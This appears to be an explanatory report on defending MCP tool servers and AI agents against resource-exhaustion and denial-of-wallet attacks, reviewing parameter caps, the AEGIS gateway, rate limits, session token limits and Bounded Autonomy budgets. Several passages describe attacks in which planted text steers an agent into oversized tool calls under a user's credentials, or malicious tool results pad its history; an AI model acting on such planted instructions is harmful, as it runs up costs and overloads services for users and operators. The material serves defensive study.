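Zhang and colleagues built a detector that looks for sudden growth in the conversation history. It gave a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 normal runs, or 0.19%. Even at that low rate, if one session in 10,000 were an attack and the detector caught every attack, about 95% of its alarms would be false. A small adjustment removed both false alarms, but a test with no false alarms in 1,050 runs can't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

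Whether this matters depends on what the operator does with an alarm. Checking all 10,094 alarms by hand would take about 336 hours at two minutes each. If the gateway instead blocked every flagged call automatically, it would refuse about 105 legitimate calls for each abusive one it stopped. Automatic blocking could be worthwhile for a tool that might generate an hour of 4K video for $2,160, but probably not for a restaurant search.

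False alarms would also affect users with large requests more often than others. A detector that looks for large values might flag the ambulance planner every Monday, but would rarely flag someone looking for lunch nearby.

### The party that can add a limit may not pay

The developer of an open-source tool server is in the best position to add a limit on request size to its code, but often doesn't run the server for anyone else. Whoever installs it pays for the load. Users will probably complain about failed searches if the limit is too low, but the developer may never hear from the people who pay when there is no limit.

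Companies that sell access to agents can also have weak incentives to prevent waste, because a seller that charges by the token earns money from a wasteful run, at least until the customer leaves. Bai and colleagues note two common criticisms of current pricing: users don't know the final cost until a task ends, and they pay for the tokens even if the task fails.

Providers tend to set limits when requests run on their own machines. Google, for example, caps the radius and the number of results in its map searches. Luo and colleagues observe that the large model providers also manage resources robustly, so an attack on one agent is unlikely to slow down the model for everyone else.

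One of MCP's design principles is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", with complex coordination left to host applications. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the July 2026 revision moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. This could work well if each of them knows which limits they are responsible for setting. Otherwise, a server developer may rely on the host to reject a 500-mile radius while the host's developer relies on the server to do it.

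### Is this just missing input validation?

A sceptic could reply that web services have always received requests from strangers, and that a developer who lets a stranger choose any radius has made a common mistake with a standard fix.

The 2019 edition of OWASP's separate list of API risks called the mistake "Lack of Resources & Rate Limiting". Security Boulevard's *API4:2019 Lack of Resources & Rate Limiting* (2021) explains that the resources a request needs depend heavily on the user's input and on what the service does with it. The 2023 edition renamed the entry "Unrestricted Resource Consumption". According to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, OWASP put more emphasis on the resources consumed than on the pace of consumption. That change covers single oversized requests such as the 500-mile search.

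The 2023 entry also covers denial of wallet. *Unrestricted Resource Consumption*, a guide to the entry, warns of unnecessary financial costs as well as denial of service. It lists timeouts, records per page and spending with outside providers among the necessary limits. Rapid7 (2023) summarises the remedy as minimum and maximum limits that fit business needs.

The evidence from agents largely supports the sceptic. AutoGPT's developers fixed the download flaw with size limits and automatic deletion, and Luo and colleagues consider such ordinary measures effective. A server that rejects any radius above 50 miles will reject 500 whether a person, a model or an attacker chose the number. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, distinguishes traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from new kinds of attack, and a single oversized request seems to be a traditional threat.

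But the OWASP entry leaves the developer to choose the limit, and it treats a limit that is too low as a fault, just like one that is too high. Agents make this choice harder in three ways.

The first reason is that a model chooses the parameters. On a restaurant website, the developer might offer a slider from 1 to 50 miles, so ordinary visitors never send 500. Attackers could always bypass the slider by writing their own requests. With an agent, ordinary users bypass it too, because the MCP specification lets the model discover and call tools automatically. A missing maximum, which previously only attackers would exploit, can now lead to accidental overloads.

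Agents also use many tools that the operator didn't write, and Priya and colleagues point out that different developers often use different names for the same quantity. Validating each call separately can miss the cost of combining tools. Suppose one tool may return up to 1,000 restaurants and another generates one picture per call at 6.7 cents. An agent that requests a picture for each of 1,000 restaurants spends $67 without exceeding either tool's limit.

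The most important difference from an ordinary web service is that untrusted text can steer an agent's requests. A web service can normally hold the account that sent a request responsible for it. But if a planted instruction leads an agent to send an oversized request, the call carries an innocent user's credentials, and blocking that account punishes the victim.

A similar problem on the web is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request with the visitor's login. A common defence is a secret code that the genuine site includes in its forms and a malicious page can't read. Agents have no equally dependable defence, because the user's instructions and the attacker's text reach the model in the same prompt, and models can't reliably tell them apart.

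## How well do caps on request parameters work?

A parameter cap is a fixed upper limit on one value in a tool call. It can stop an oversized call before any work begins. But someone first has to find the parameter that causes the load and choose its limit, and both are harder than enforcing the cap.

### A maximum in the schema

The simplest cap takes one line in a tool's input schema. The restaurant search could declare its radius like this:

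```json
"radius_miles": {
  "type": "number",
  "minimum": 0,
  "maximum": 50
}
```

The model can read the limit before it writes a call, so it may never ask for 500 miles. But the limit isn't enforced unless some program checks incoming calls against it. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a demonstration in which every call passes through a gateway but only the tool server checks calls against the schema. Software libraries can also fail to enforce limits. *MCPGuard* (2026) compares MCP's specification with a development kit that implements it, and gives the example of a setting that must lie between 0 and 1, which the kit includes without enforcing the range.

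Developers also write many limits in plain language, which a model can read but a validator can't apply. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that 77% of parameter descriptions included a constraint. That figure covers all constraints, including required formats, so it doesn't show how many descriptions contain a numerical limit.

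Caldeira's demonstration compares two versions of a fictional bank's transfer tool, which requires an approval code for transfers above $10,000. One version explains this rule in a description, and the other encodes it in the schema. Both refused a $12,500 transfer without the code. The first returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent stopped. The second named the missing field, so the agent added the code from the user's prompt and succeeded on its second attempt. Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call, so the demonstration illustrates how recovery works but doesn't measure how often agents recover.

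Likewise, when a request exceeds a cap, an error that states the 50-mile maximum lets the model retry with that value, while an error that omits it may lead the model to try 400 miles and then 300.

Since July 2026, MCP schemas can also contain conditional rules. For example, a developer could allow 100 images at low quality but only four at high quality. But the schema language can't multiply two parameters, so it can limit an image's width and height but not its total pixels. Limits of 10,000 pixels on each side still allow an image of 100 million pixels, which takes 400 MB at 4 bytes per pixel.

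### Why one limit per tool doesn't scale

An operator with many tools has to find the right parameter to cap in each one. Priya and colleagues note that the maximum number of results may be called `limit`, `maxResults` or `count` in text tools, and that location tools use names such as `radius` and `initial_radius`. Each parameter also needs its own cap, because 1,000 database records may be harmless while 1,000 generated images cost $67 at the price quoted earlier.

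Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, an average of about 14 each, although half had eight or fewer. At that average, a company with 20 servers would have about 280 tools. If 47% of them had a risky parameter, as in the sample that Priya and colleagues labelled, the company would need at least one rule for each of about 130 tools.

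None of the 2,766 tools had a seriously malformed schema. But a well-formed schema can still accept any number, so the tools may not have sensible limits.

New servers keep arriving as well. Afsar counted 16,548 in the official registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August.

### How AEGIS builds its rules

Priya and colleagues built AEGIS to make one rule work for many tools. It runs inside ContextForge, IBM's open-source gateway. According to Araujo's *ContextForge*, the gateway lets plugins inspect an agent's activity at set points, including when the agent calls a tool. A policy engine, Open Policy Agent (OPA), makes the final decision by comparing a structured description of the call with written rules.

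AEGIS prepares those rules before the gateway handles real traffic:

1. It collects the definition of every tool registered with the gateway.
2. A language model, Claude 4 Sonnet in the experiments, labels each tool's modality (the kind of data it mainly handles) and its operation: retrieve, transform or delete.
3. The model looks for parameters that could cause excessive resource use. It labels each one as volumetric (how much data), timebound (how long) or qualitative (how good the output is), and maps its name to a shared vocabulary.
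4. A program checks the labels. If one fails, AEGIS asks the model again or refers the tool to a person. It stores the labels that pass.
5. A load generator calls the tool with larger and larger values and different numbers of simultaneous users.
6. AEGIS selects the highest value that keeps errors within an acceptable rate at every load, and writes it into the rule.

When an agent later calls a tool, the gateway looks up the stored labels, translates the parameter names and passes the result to OPA. The gateway forwards calls within the limits and rejects the rest. This stage uses no language model, so hidden text in a call can't cause one to make an exception. A misleading tool description could still affect the labels during preparation, but the experiments didn't test this.

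The automatic check in step 4 catches names that aren't in the vocabulary and parameters that don't exist, but it misses plausible mistakes, such as mapping a radius to "precision", because both names are valid. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a different system for turning written policies into automatic checks, warns that an enforcement layer without judgment applies faulty rules exactly as written.

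### From an image tool to a rule

Priya and colleagues use a tool called `generateImages` as their example. It has two parameters, `n` for the number of images and `resolution`. The language model labels the tool as an image tool that transforms data, and labels the parameters like this:

| Original name | Type | Shared name |
|---|---|---|
| `n` | Volumetric | `num_records` |
| `resolution` | Qualitative | `resolution` |

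With a limit of 10 images and 1,024 pixels per side, which are illustrative numbers, the rule looks roughly like this:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.server.name == "image-server"
  input.image.transform.volumetric.num_records <= 10
  input.image.transform.qualitative.resolution <= 1024
}
```

The first line blocks every call unless a rule allows it. If an agent asks for 1,000 images, the gateway translates `n` into `num_records`, OPA checks 1,000 against the limit of 10, and the gateway rejects the call. The same rule covers another image-generation tool on the same server that calls the number `count`.

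The vocabulary leaves out some of the parameters that raise costs most. Its image terms include width, height, scaling and number of images, but not the quality setting, which can raise the price of an image 15-fold, or the number of steps a diffusion model runs. Its text terms include record counts, filters and crawl depth, but not the text of a database query, so a cap on `num_records` would allow a query that reads a 12 TiB table and returns only 20 rows.

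### How accurate are the labels?

Priya and colleagues compared the language model's labels with their manual labels for 937 tools. The last column below shows the score for always giving the most common label.

| Task | AEGIS | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| Operation | 97.4% | 61.0% |
| Whether a tool is risky | 92.0% | 52.9% |
| Parameter type | 100% | Unknown |
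| Mapping names to the vocabulary | 83.2% | Unknown |

The operation score is better evidence of the model's skill than the 98.7% modality score. Labelling every tool as text would have scored about 93% on modality, because 869 of the 937 tools are text tools, whereas no single operation label would have scored above 61%. The model mislabelled the modality of about 12 tools on average. If most of those were among the 68 non-text tools, its accuracy on images, video and locations could be far below 98.7%.

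The model recognised 85.7% of the 441 risky tools, which is the most important figure for protecting a backend. It missed about 63 and wrongly flagged about 12 safe tools. AEGIS tests only the parameters that the model identifies, so an unrecognised parameter gets no limit. The model recognised the same share in all three runs, which suggests that it may miss the same tools each time and that running it again wouldn't help much.

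The model scored lowest on name mapping, at 83.2%, which means it got about 157 tools wrong if each tool received one score. More than half of the tools had no risky parameter to map. If the scoring counted an empty answer as correct for those, the model made at least one mistake on about a third of the rest.

The perfect score for parameter types is puzzling, since the model can't classify a parameter it didn't find. The researchers may have scored only the parameters it found.

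All of these scores may overstate performance on new tools, because Priya and colleagues built the vocabulary from the same 56 servers and drew the hints in the model's instructions from the same 937 definitions. One hint, for example, lists violin plots and Sankey diagrams as signs of an image tool. A fairer test would use servers that the researchers hadn't examined when they wrote the instructions. Newer models than Claude 4 Sonnet would probably make fewer mistakes, though.

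If the gateway has no stored labels for a tool, AEGIS lets the call through unchecked. This keeps newly added tools working but can leave them completely unprotected until the labelling is finished.

### How AEGIS chose a limit of 10

To test the whole system, Priya and colleagues built a server that returns pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images, and ran it on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. They tried requests for 1, 10, 50, 80 and 100 pictures with 10 to 1,000 simultaneous users, and aimed to keep errors below 0.1%.

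Requests for 10 pictures met that target at every load, so AEGIS set the cap at 10. The next value tested was 50, so the server might also have handled 20 or 40. The cap also has to work with 1,000 simultaneous users, so it may be much too strict when traffic is light and one user could safely request 100 pictures.

Calibrating one parameter of one tool took 118 runs of about eight minutes each, or almost 16 hours. The language model labels a tool in half a second, so labelling a company's 130 risky tools would take about a minute. Load tests of this length for all 130 would take about 85 days on one machine. The shared vocabulary saves the work of writing rules, but each server still needs its own measurements.

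For a paid tool, calibration can also be expensive. The researchers tested 35 combinations of load and picture count. If each simulated user made one request per combination, the users would request about 454,000 pictures in total. At 6.7 cents per generated picture, that would cost about $30,000.

Many operators can't run such tests, because they don't control the server. Afsar found that 49.7% of the servers in the registry were available only as remote services in August 2026. Pushing another company's server until it fails, without permission, would itself be an attack.

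### What happened when 200 users asked for 1,000 images

Priya and colleagues then simulated an attack in which 200 users each requested 1,000 pictures at the same time:

| | Without AEGIS | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Requests counted as successful | 4 | 200 |
| Requests counted as failed | 196 | 0 |
| Median response time | 15.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Total running time | 146 seconds | 4.2 seconds |

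The server clearly had trouble handling the requests without a cap, and the problem disappeared when AEGIS was in front of it. But every request exceeded the cap of 10, so AEGIS should have rejected all 200. The paper doesn't explain how the requests could have succeeded.

The researchers may have counted a quick refusal as a success. In that case nobody received any pictures, whereas the four successful requests without AEGIS presumably returned 4,000. Or the gateway may have reduced each request to 10 pictures, which would have delivered 2,000, but the paper describes rejecting requests and never mentions reducing a value.

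The response time is inconclusive. A median of 2.4 seconds seems slow for a refusal. IBM's *How ContextForge Fits the Criteria for Selecting an Enterprise MCP Gateway*, a draft guide, recommends that a gateway add less than 10 milliseconds to 95% of requests. But refusals could easily take longer on a laptop handling 200 simultaneous connections.

The test also had no ordinary users, so a gateway that refused every call might have produced the same result. To show that the cap protects other people, the researchers could have mixed 150 users who wanted five pictures each with 50 who wanted 1,000, and counted how many of the 150 got their pictures. They could also have included legitimate requests for 30 or 40 pictures, to measure how often the cap refuses useful work.

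The test also doesn't show that one oversized call can overload this server. It used 200 simultaneous abusers, each requesting only about 3 MB of image data. That is closer to a flood, which the paper's threat model excludes, than to a single agent with an extreme parameter.

Several other figures in the results don't add up:

- Average processor use is higher than the maximum, both without AEGIS (36.4% against 24.9%) and with it (47.8% against 29.1%).
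- Average memory use with AEGIS is given as 4.17 MB, exactly the same number as the running time in seconds, which looks like a copying error.
- The throughput with AEGIS is given as 30 requests per second, but 200 requests in 4.17 seconds is about 48.
- The throughput without AEGIS, 1.34 requests per second, matches the 196 failed requests divided by the running time. Counting only successful requests would give about 0.03.

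These errors cast little doubt on the basic finding that rejecting large requests relieves a server, but they make it unwise to quote the size of the improvement. Priya and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept and plan to test real services next.

### Parameter rules in other gateways

Several other gateways can enforce a cap, but the operator has to supply the parameter name and the number. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a part of Traefik's gateway documentation, describes "less than" and "less than or equal" tests for any tool argument. A rule can take the limit from the user's login token, so an ambulance planner could have a maximum radius of 50 km and everyone else 10 km. An attacker who steers the planner's agent with hidden instructions would get the higher limit too.

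Docker and AWS both use Cedar, a language for access rules. Docker's *MCP policy reference* shows a rule that allows an expense approval of up to 500, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a similar one for refunds below $500. A company can take these limits from its spending rules, but a safe limit on images or kilometres depends on the backend, so someone has to measure or estimate it.

Docker's rules can match a tool by name alone, and such a rule applies to every server that has a tool with that name. A cap meant for a restaurant's `search` tool could therefore also restrict an archive's `search` tool, unless the rule names the server.

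AWS ties each rule more closely to a particular tool. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, every tool becomes a separate action with its own typed inputs, so an operator must write separate conditions for one tool's `limit` and another's `count`. AWS's *Limitations* lists limits of 1,000 policies per policy engine and 200 KB of policies per resource. About 600 rules the length of the refund example would fill the 200 KB, which is plenty for 130 risky tools but could be tight for a very large company.

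Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* describes rules, written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), that can read a call's arguments. CEL can multiply, so a rule could limit width times height, which a schema can't do. The first rule that matches a call decides whether it is allowed, so a pixel limit never takes effect if a general rule allowing image calls comes before it.

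Some gateways have tool rules that can't check parameter values. According to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, the gateway's MCP authorization rules can use a tool's name but not its arguments. An operator who wants a cap has to put it in a separate policy for the route. Red Hat describes an MCP gateway setup that checks which user may call which tool, but its published examples don't limit the size of a request.

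| Gateway | Can its rules cap a parameter? | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS in ContextForge | Yes, using shared names | Tools without labels pass unchecked |
| Traefik | Yes | Some clients lose their connection after a refusal |
| Docker | Yes | A rule can match the same tool name on several servers |
| AWS | Yes | Each tool's inputs need their own conditions |
| Envoy AI Gateway | Yes | The first matching rule decides |
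| agentgateway | Yes, in a route policy | Ordinary MCP authorization rules can't read arguments |
| Red Hat's setup | Not in the published examples | The rules control access to tools |

This comparison relies on the companies' documentation, which describes features but doesn't measure how well they stop overloads or how many legitimate calls they refuse.

### Could tool developers supply the labels?

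The developer of a tool usually knows what its parameters mean, and could publish that information so that a language model doesn't have to guess. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this. The developer adds a mapping to the tool's schema, which a gateway uses to turn the parameters into a description of who is acting, what they are doing, which object is involved and any further context.

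Gateways could then check parameters without a separate labelling step. But the draft's categories concern access rights, not workload, so two developers could still put the same quantity into the context under different names. The gateway would also have to trust the mapping, and a careless or malicious developer could leave out a parameter that needs a cap.

Many developers might not add the mapping either. MCP already has optional hints about a tool's behaviour, and Afsar found that 58.8% of tools had none. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had no hints at all.

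### When a parameter is missing

A cap on a parameter may not take effect when the agent leaves that parameter out. Suppose a crawler fetches every page by default, and the gateway forbids requests for more than 100 pages. If the agent doesn't specify a number, the gateway has no value to check, and the crawler fetches every page.

Docker's documentation explains that the effect of a missing argument depends on the form of the rule. A rule that forbids large values doesn't match if the argument is missing, so it doesn't block the call. A rule that permits only small values doesn't match either, but the gateway then refuses the call because no other rule allows it. The second form is safer, though it also blocks harmless calls that rely on a sensible default. The `generateImages` rule has this form, so it would reject a request for one image if the agent didn't specify a resolution. A tool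 developer can avoid the problem by giving each important parameter a modest default and also enforcing the maximum in the server.

### When a refusal causes trouble

The way a gateway refuses a call can also affect the user. By default, Traefik's gateway returns HTTP error 403, which many MCP clients treat as a broken session. According to Traefik's documentation, Claude Desktop can't use the connection again until the user restarts the application, while VSCode recovers by itself. An attacker who induces one call above the cap could therefore cut a user off from tools, even though the backend is safe. Traefik lets operators return a normal status code with the error in the message instead.

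Docker's gateway can ask the user to approve certain calls instead of refusing them outright, so an operator could allow up to 10 images automatically and require confirmation for 11 to 100. This would help someone who genuinely needs a larger batch. If the agent's software can't show the question to the user, the gateway refuses the call.

Operators can also check whether a cap would block legitimate calls before it takes effect. SecureAuth, which sells a gateway with rules for individual arguments, lets operators try a new rule on test cases. An operator could test a proposed limit on a month of ordinary calls and count how many it would block.

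### Splitting a large request

A user who needs 1,000 pictures can get around a cap of 10 per call by making 100 calls. In the CIFAR-10 test, the server handled 1,000 simultaneous requests for 10 pictures each, so it could probably cope with one agent sending all 100 calls at once. If 200 agents did the same, the server would receive 20,000 calls, 20 times the largest load in the calibration. Every call would be within the cap, so stopping them would require a limit on the total.

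## What do budgets, quotas and isolation add?

A budget can catch a user who splits a request for 1,000 pictures into 100 calls, because it adds up the work of every call. But it limits only what it counts, so a cap on calls or model tokens can miss an hour of database work. Isolation lets a heavy request run but keeps it away from the resources other users need.

### Rate limits

A typical rate limiter gives each user a store of credits that refills at a fixed rate, and each call uses one credit. If a user of the image server starts with 20 credits and gets 20 more each minute, 100 calls for 10 pictures each take at least four minutes. This slows down a user who splits a large request into many calls, but the 500-mile search is a single call and uses only one credit.

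Model Context Protocol requires a rate limit but doesn't specify how strict it must be, or make heavy calls count for more. Since July 2026, each web request has included the tool's name in its headers, so gateways can limit rates without reading the body, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out. An operator could allow 60 restaurant searches a minute but only two videos. But the gateway would still count an 8-second clip and an hour of video as one call each.

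A limiter's protection also depends on whether it counts calls per client or across all clients. Progress' *Rate limiting in OpenEdge MCP Server* (2026) describes a limiter that counts each client's calls separately by default but can apply one shared cap instead. If hidden text on a popular web page leads 200 users' agents to send one heavy call each, no client exceeds its own limit. A shared cap could protect the server, but it might also reject calls from users whose agents never saw the page.

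### Charging each call by its estimated cost

A credit system works better if it deducts more credits for heavy calls, but the operator then has to estimate each call's load before running it. Some of the clearest published methods for estimating load are for GraphQL, a query language that lets a program request several linked lists of records at once. GitHub's *Resource limitations* explains that one complex GraphQL call can do the work of thousands of ordinary requests, so counting calls would badly underestimate the load.

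In GitHub's example, a program requests 50 software projects. For each project it also wants 20 proposed code changes and 20 reported issues, with 10 comments on each, and it adds a list of 10 followers:

| Records requested | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 50 | 50 |
| Proposed changes | 50 × 20 | 1,000 |
| Comments on changes | 50 × 20 × 10 | 10,000 |
| Issues | 50 × 20 | 1,000 |
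| Comments on issues | 50 × 20 × 10 | 10,000 |
| Followers | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **22,060** |

GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* allows 1 to 100 records per list and 500,000 records per call, so this query passes. If an agent raised every list to 100, the query would request 2,020,200 records and GitHub would refuse it. Each list would still be within its own limit, so a check has to multiply the list sizes to catch the problem.

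The server can do this calculation before it fetches any data. Cha, Wittern and colleagues (2020) developed a method that provably gives an upper limit on the work a query requires, in time proportional to the query's length. They tested it on 10,000 queries and responses from two commercial services.

A query can require far less work than its calculated maximum. In an example from Buildkite's *GraphQL resource limits*, a query requests up to 500 records but uses only about 13 points if the customer has 10. By the same count, 500 records would use about 503 points. Refusing queries based on their maximum can therefore block harmless ones, but the actual work is known only after the query has run. IBM's *GraphQL Cost Directives* suggests using the maximum to refuse dangerous queries and counting the actual work against users' rate limits.

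In case its estimates turn out too low, GitHub also limits each user to 60 seconds of processor time for GraphQL per minute, which is equivalent to keeping one processor fully busy. This limit can't prevent the first query that uses a lot of processor time, but it can stop a user from repeating it.

Most agent tools have no equivalent of GraphQL's nested lists, so the operator needs a formula for each tool, such as origins times destinations for a distance matrix. For BigQuery, a gateway could get the byte count from the validator described earlier and convert it into a price. With a $10 budget, it would refuse the $75 query that reads the whole 12 TiB table and accept the $3.75 version that reads two columns.

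The checker needs its own limits. GraphQL.js' *Operation Complexity Controls* warns that deeply nested queries can slow down some cost checkers or cause them to get stuck. If the checker is a language model, an attacker can also raise the cost of running it, because the operator pays for every token it reads and writes.

### Timeouts, concurrency limits and separate pools

Timeouts and concurrency limits restrict the damage even if nobody can estimate how much work a call will take. In the earlier example, eight 60-second searches blocked all eight of the restaurant server's workers. If the server stopped each search after 10 seconds and let each user run at most two at a time, one user could block only two workers. The other six could handle 60 ordinary searches a second, three times the normal traffic.

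Four users with two heavy searches each could still fill the server. To prevent this, the operator could reserve six workers for searches within 50 miles and send larger ones to the other two. Ordinary searches would keep their six workers however many large ones arrived. Legitimate large searches could wait longer, though. If each took a minute, a queue of eight would take four minutes to clear.

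The server has to choose a pool before it runs the request. This is easy when the request contains a search radius but hard when it is a free-text database query, unless callers declare the time and memory they need, as they do with Overpass. The pools also need to be separate at every layer. If both groups of workers use the same database, a large search can still slow it down for everyone.

Memory and disk space need similar limits. If each session runs in its own container with a fixed share of both, a request that needs 50 GB of memory crashes only that session.

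For ordinary requests, the Model Context Protocol lets a client restart its timeout whenever the server reports progress, but recommends a maximum timeout that applies regardless of progress. Without that maximum, a faulty or malicious server could keep a request open indefinitely by repeatedly reporting progress.

### What cancelling a long job recovers

MCP's background tasks are meant to keep running past these timeouts. The Agentic AI Foundation gives video conversion and database migration as examples, and both can put a heavy load on a backend.

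A client can ask the server to cancel a task, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and may continue the work, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. *SEP-2663*, the proposal for this design, explains that in many applications a separate worker decides whether and when to stop (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026).

The savings depend on what that worker does. Suppose the user cancels the earlier batch of 40 ten-minute video jobs (400 machine-minutes in total) after it has run on four machines for 25 minutes. Eight videos are finished, four are half done and 28 are waiting.

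| What the server does after the cancellation | Machine-minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Stops all work immediately | 300 (75%) |
| Finishes the four current videos and drops the rest | 280 (70%) |
| Acknowledges the request but continues | 0 |

A task's lifetime doesn't guarantee that the work will stop either. The server can make the lifetime unlimited, and it doesn't have to discard a task whose lifetime has expired.

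The November 2025 version of MCP's task rules recommended that operators limit task lifetimes and the number of tasks each client can run at once, and that they monitor resource use. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) moved tasks from the core specification into an extension. The extension's security advice mainly covers access to tasks and omits these limits. Operators can still set them, but developers who read only the new text may not realise they need to.

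Per-client limits are also hard to enforce on a server without logins because, as Chang and McCaffrey note, the server can't reliably tell whether two tasks belong to the same caller unless it keeps extra records. Before the July release, Akamai warned that attackers could disrupt services by abusing background work.

MCP's current rules on resource use are therefore much stricter for the rate of calls than for long jobs:

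| Resource control | Current MCP rule |
|---|---|
| Rate of tool calls | The server must limit it, but can choose the number |
| Timeout for an ordinary request | The client should set one, with a maximum that applies regardless of progress |
| Cancelled ordinary request | The server should stop and free resources, with exceptions such as work it can't cancel |
| Cancelled background task | The server must acknowledge the request but needn't stop |
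| Number of simultaneous tasks | No recommended limit |

### Four limits on a session

Zhang and colleagues turned the four safeguards from their survey into limits that the host checks before it sends each new prompt to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The moderate ones were:

| What the host checks | When it stops the session |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | Above 20,000 tokens in one turn or 50,000 in the session |
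| Growth | If a prompt is over 10,000 tokens longer than the last one, or if the increase is over 2,000 tokens and over three times the first prompt's length |
| Repeated calls | After five rounds of tool calls in a row, three calls in one turn or 15 in total |
| Total spending | Above 10 cents |

The 50-call session from earlier used 1.3 million input tokens. Its prompts grew by only 1,000 tokens with each call, so the growth check wouldn't stop it. The limit on consecutive rounds would end it at about the sixth turn, after fewer than 30,000 tokens.

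In a replay of 41 recorded attacks, the four limits together stopped every attack at all three settings. The growth check usually acted first. Without it, five of the six attack types lasted two to four turns longer and used 4 to 15 times the resources before another limit stopped them.

A recorded attack can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built seven test sequences, most of them designed to avoid the growth check. The moderate limits stopped all seven before any of them cost more than 10.5 cents. That maximum is slightly over the 10-cent budget because the host blocks the next call only after the total has passed the limit.

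The live tests were smaller. In one set of 25 attack sessions, the host stopped 23, and the provider rejected the other two because their requests were too large. In a separate test with Mistral, the host blocked all 10 attack sessions and completed all 20 normal tasks, but those tasks had only four steps and so could not exceed the moderate limit of five rounds.

That limit interrupted all 60 of the longer workflows described earlier, so the researchers changed it to account for the growth of the history. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 and, combined with the other limits, still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But this wasn't an independent test, because the researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the rule. The spending limit still stopped seven of those workflows.

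A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens stopped the main types of attack and avoided the growth check's two false alarms. But it acted later, letting through an average of 26% of the attack's usage, compared with 5% for an adjusted version of the growth check. An operator that cares more about uninterrupted work than about a few cents of extra usage might reasonably prefer the ceiling.

The host can also shorten the history without ending the session. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, the agent succeeded at only two with each of two providers when the host deleted those results. When the host replaced them with short summaries of the facts, the agent succeeded at 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. The host wrote the summaries using fixed rules, so they required no extra model calls.

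A session limit doesn't cap the total across sessions. If 10,000 attacked sessions a day each stopped at 10 cents, the operator would still lose $1,000 a day, compared with $8,200 in the earlier example. The operator would also need a daily limit.

The bigger gap for tool operators is that all four limits measure use of the model. A 500-mile search adds no more text to the history than a 5-mile search if both return 20 restaurants. A tool that generates an hour of 4K video may return only a link. The host could add tool prices to its spending total, but checking the total only after each call would be too late to prevent the $2,160 charge.

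### Reserving the cost first

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, avoid this kind of overshoot for model tokens by reserving the maximum cost of each call in advance. Their system works like this:

1. The host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks, such as finding an order and issuing a refund. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones.
2. Each subtask gets a token budget once. Retrying or replanning doesn't renew it.
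3. Before each model call, a gateway reserves enough tokens for the prompt and the longest allowed reply. It returns the unused part afterwards.
4. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the actual business records. It then passes a short set of facts to the next subtask, which leaves any padding behind.
5. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host can restart it from the last verified state. The whole task has at most three such attempts, which share a reserve of 10% of its tokens.

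The size of a subtask's budget comes from normal runs:

budget = 1.02 × the larger of the reference demand and the first call's reservation

The reference demand is a deliberately high estimate. It starts from the 95th percentile of the training tasks, ranked by each task's most demanding subtask, and is then adjusted for prediction errors.

Suppose the reference demand is 40,000 tokens, which gives a budget of 40,800. The first call has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 16,000, so the gateway reserves 24,000. If the call uses only 9,000, 31,800 remain. A malicious tool then returns 30,000 tokens of padding. The next call would need to reserve 55,000, so the gateway refuses it before the model reads the padding.

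### How well did Bounded Autonomy work?

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, most of them customer service for airlines, shops, telecom companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of the controls. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Change with the defence | Task success |
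|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four blocks of padding that stay in the history | 274,700 | −22.5% | Fell from 57% to 43% |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of extra text | 912,800 | −76.9% | Fell by 3 percentage points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | −5.1% | Rose from 43% to 48% |

The defence saved the most tokens against the oversized result because that attack did the most damage. Normal tasks used about 179,000 tokens, and the false errors had raised that by only 22%. In the first attack, the researchers inserted the padding as a user message instead of a tool result, and a model may be more inclined to follow instructions in a user message.

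On normal tasks, the defence barely changed overall token use and did not lower overall success rates. Qwen succeeded on 76% of tasks with or without it, and used 0.2% more tokens with it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 1.4% fewer tokens, and its success rate rose from 83% to 86%. Results varied by type of task. On telecom tasks, for example, Qwen used 9.1% more tokens and its success rate fell by 3 percentage points.

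These comparisons leave out the work of dividing tasks into subtasks, because both agents had the same subtasks. Someone has to define the subtasks in advance, write a check for each and collect normal runs to set the budgets. That may be practical for refunds but much harder for open-ended research.

The ability to recover raised Qwen's task completion rate under the three attacks from 21–31% to 55–64%, averaged over all intensities. A strict budget alone would have limited resource use but let the attacker interrupt most of the work.

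Like the four session limits, these budgets count model tokens, not the tool's work. Chen and colleagues set separate limits of 400 tool calls per task, 120 seconds per call and 2,100 seconds for the whole run. An agent could run 60-second restaurant searches one after another for almost 35 minutes without reaching any of these limits.

### When a spending cap reacts too late

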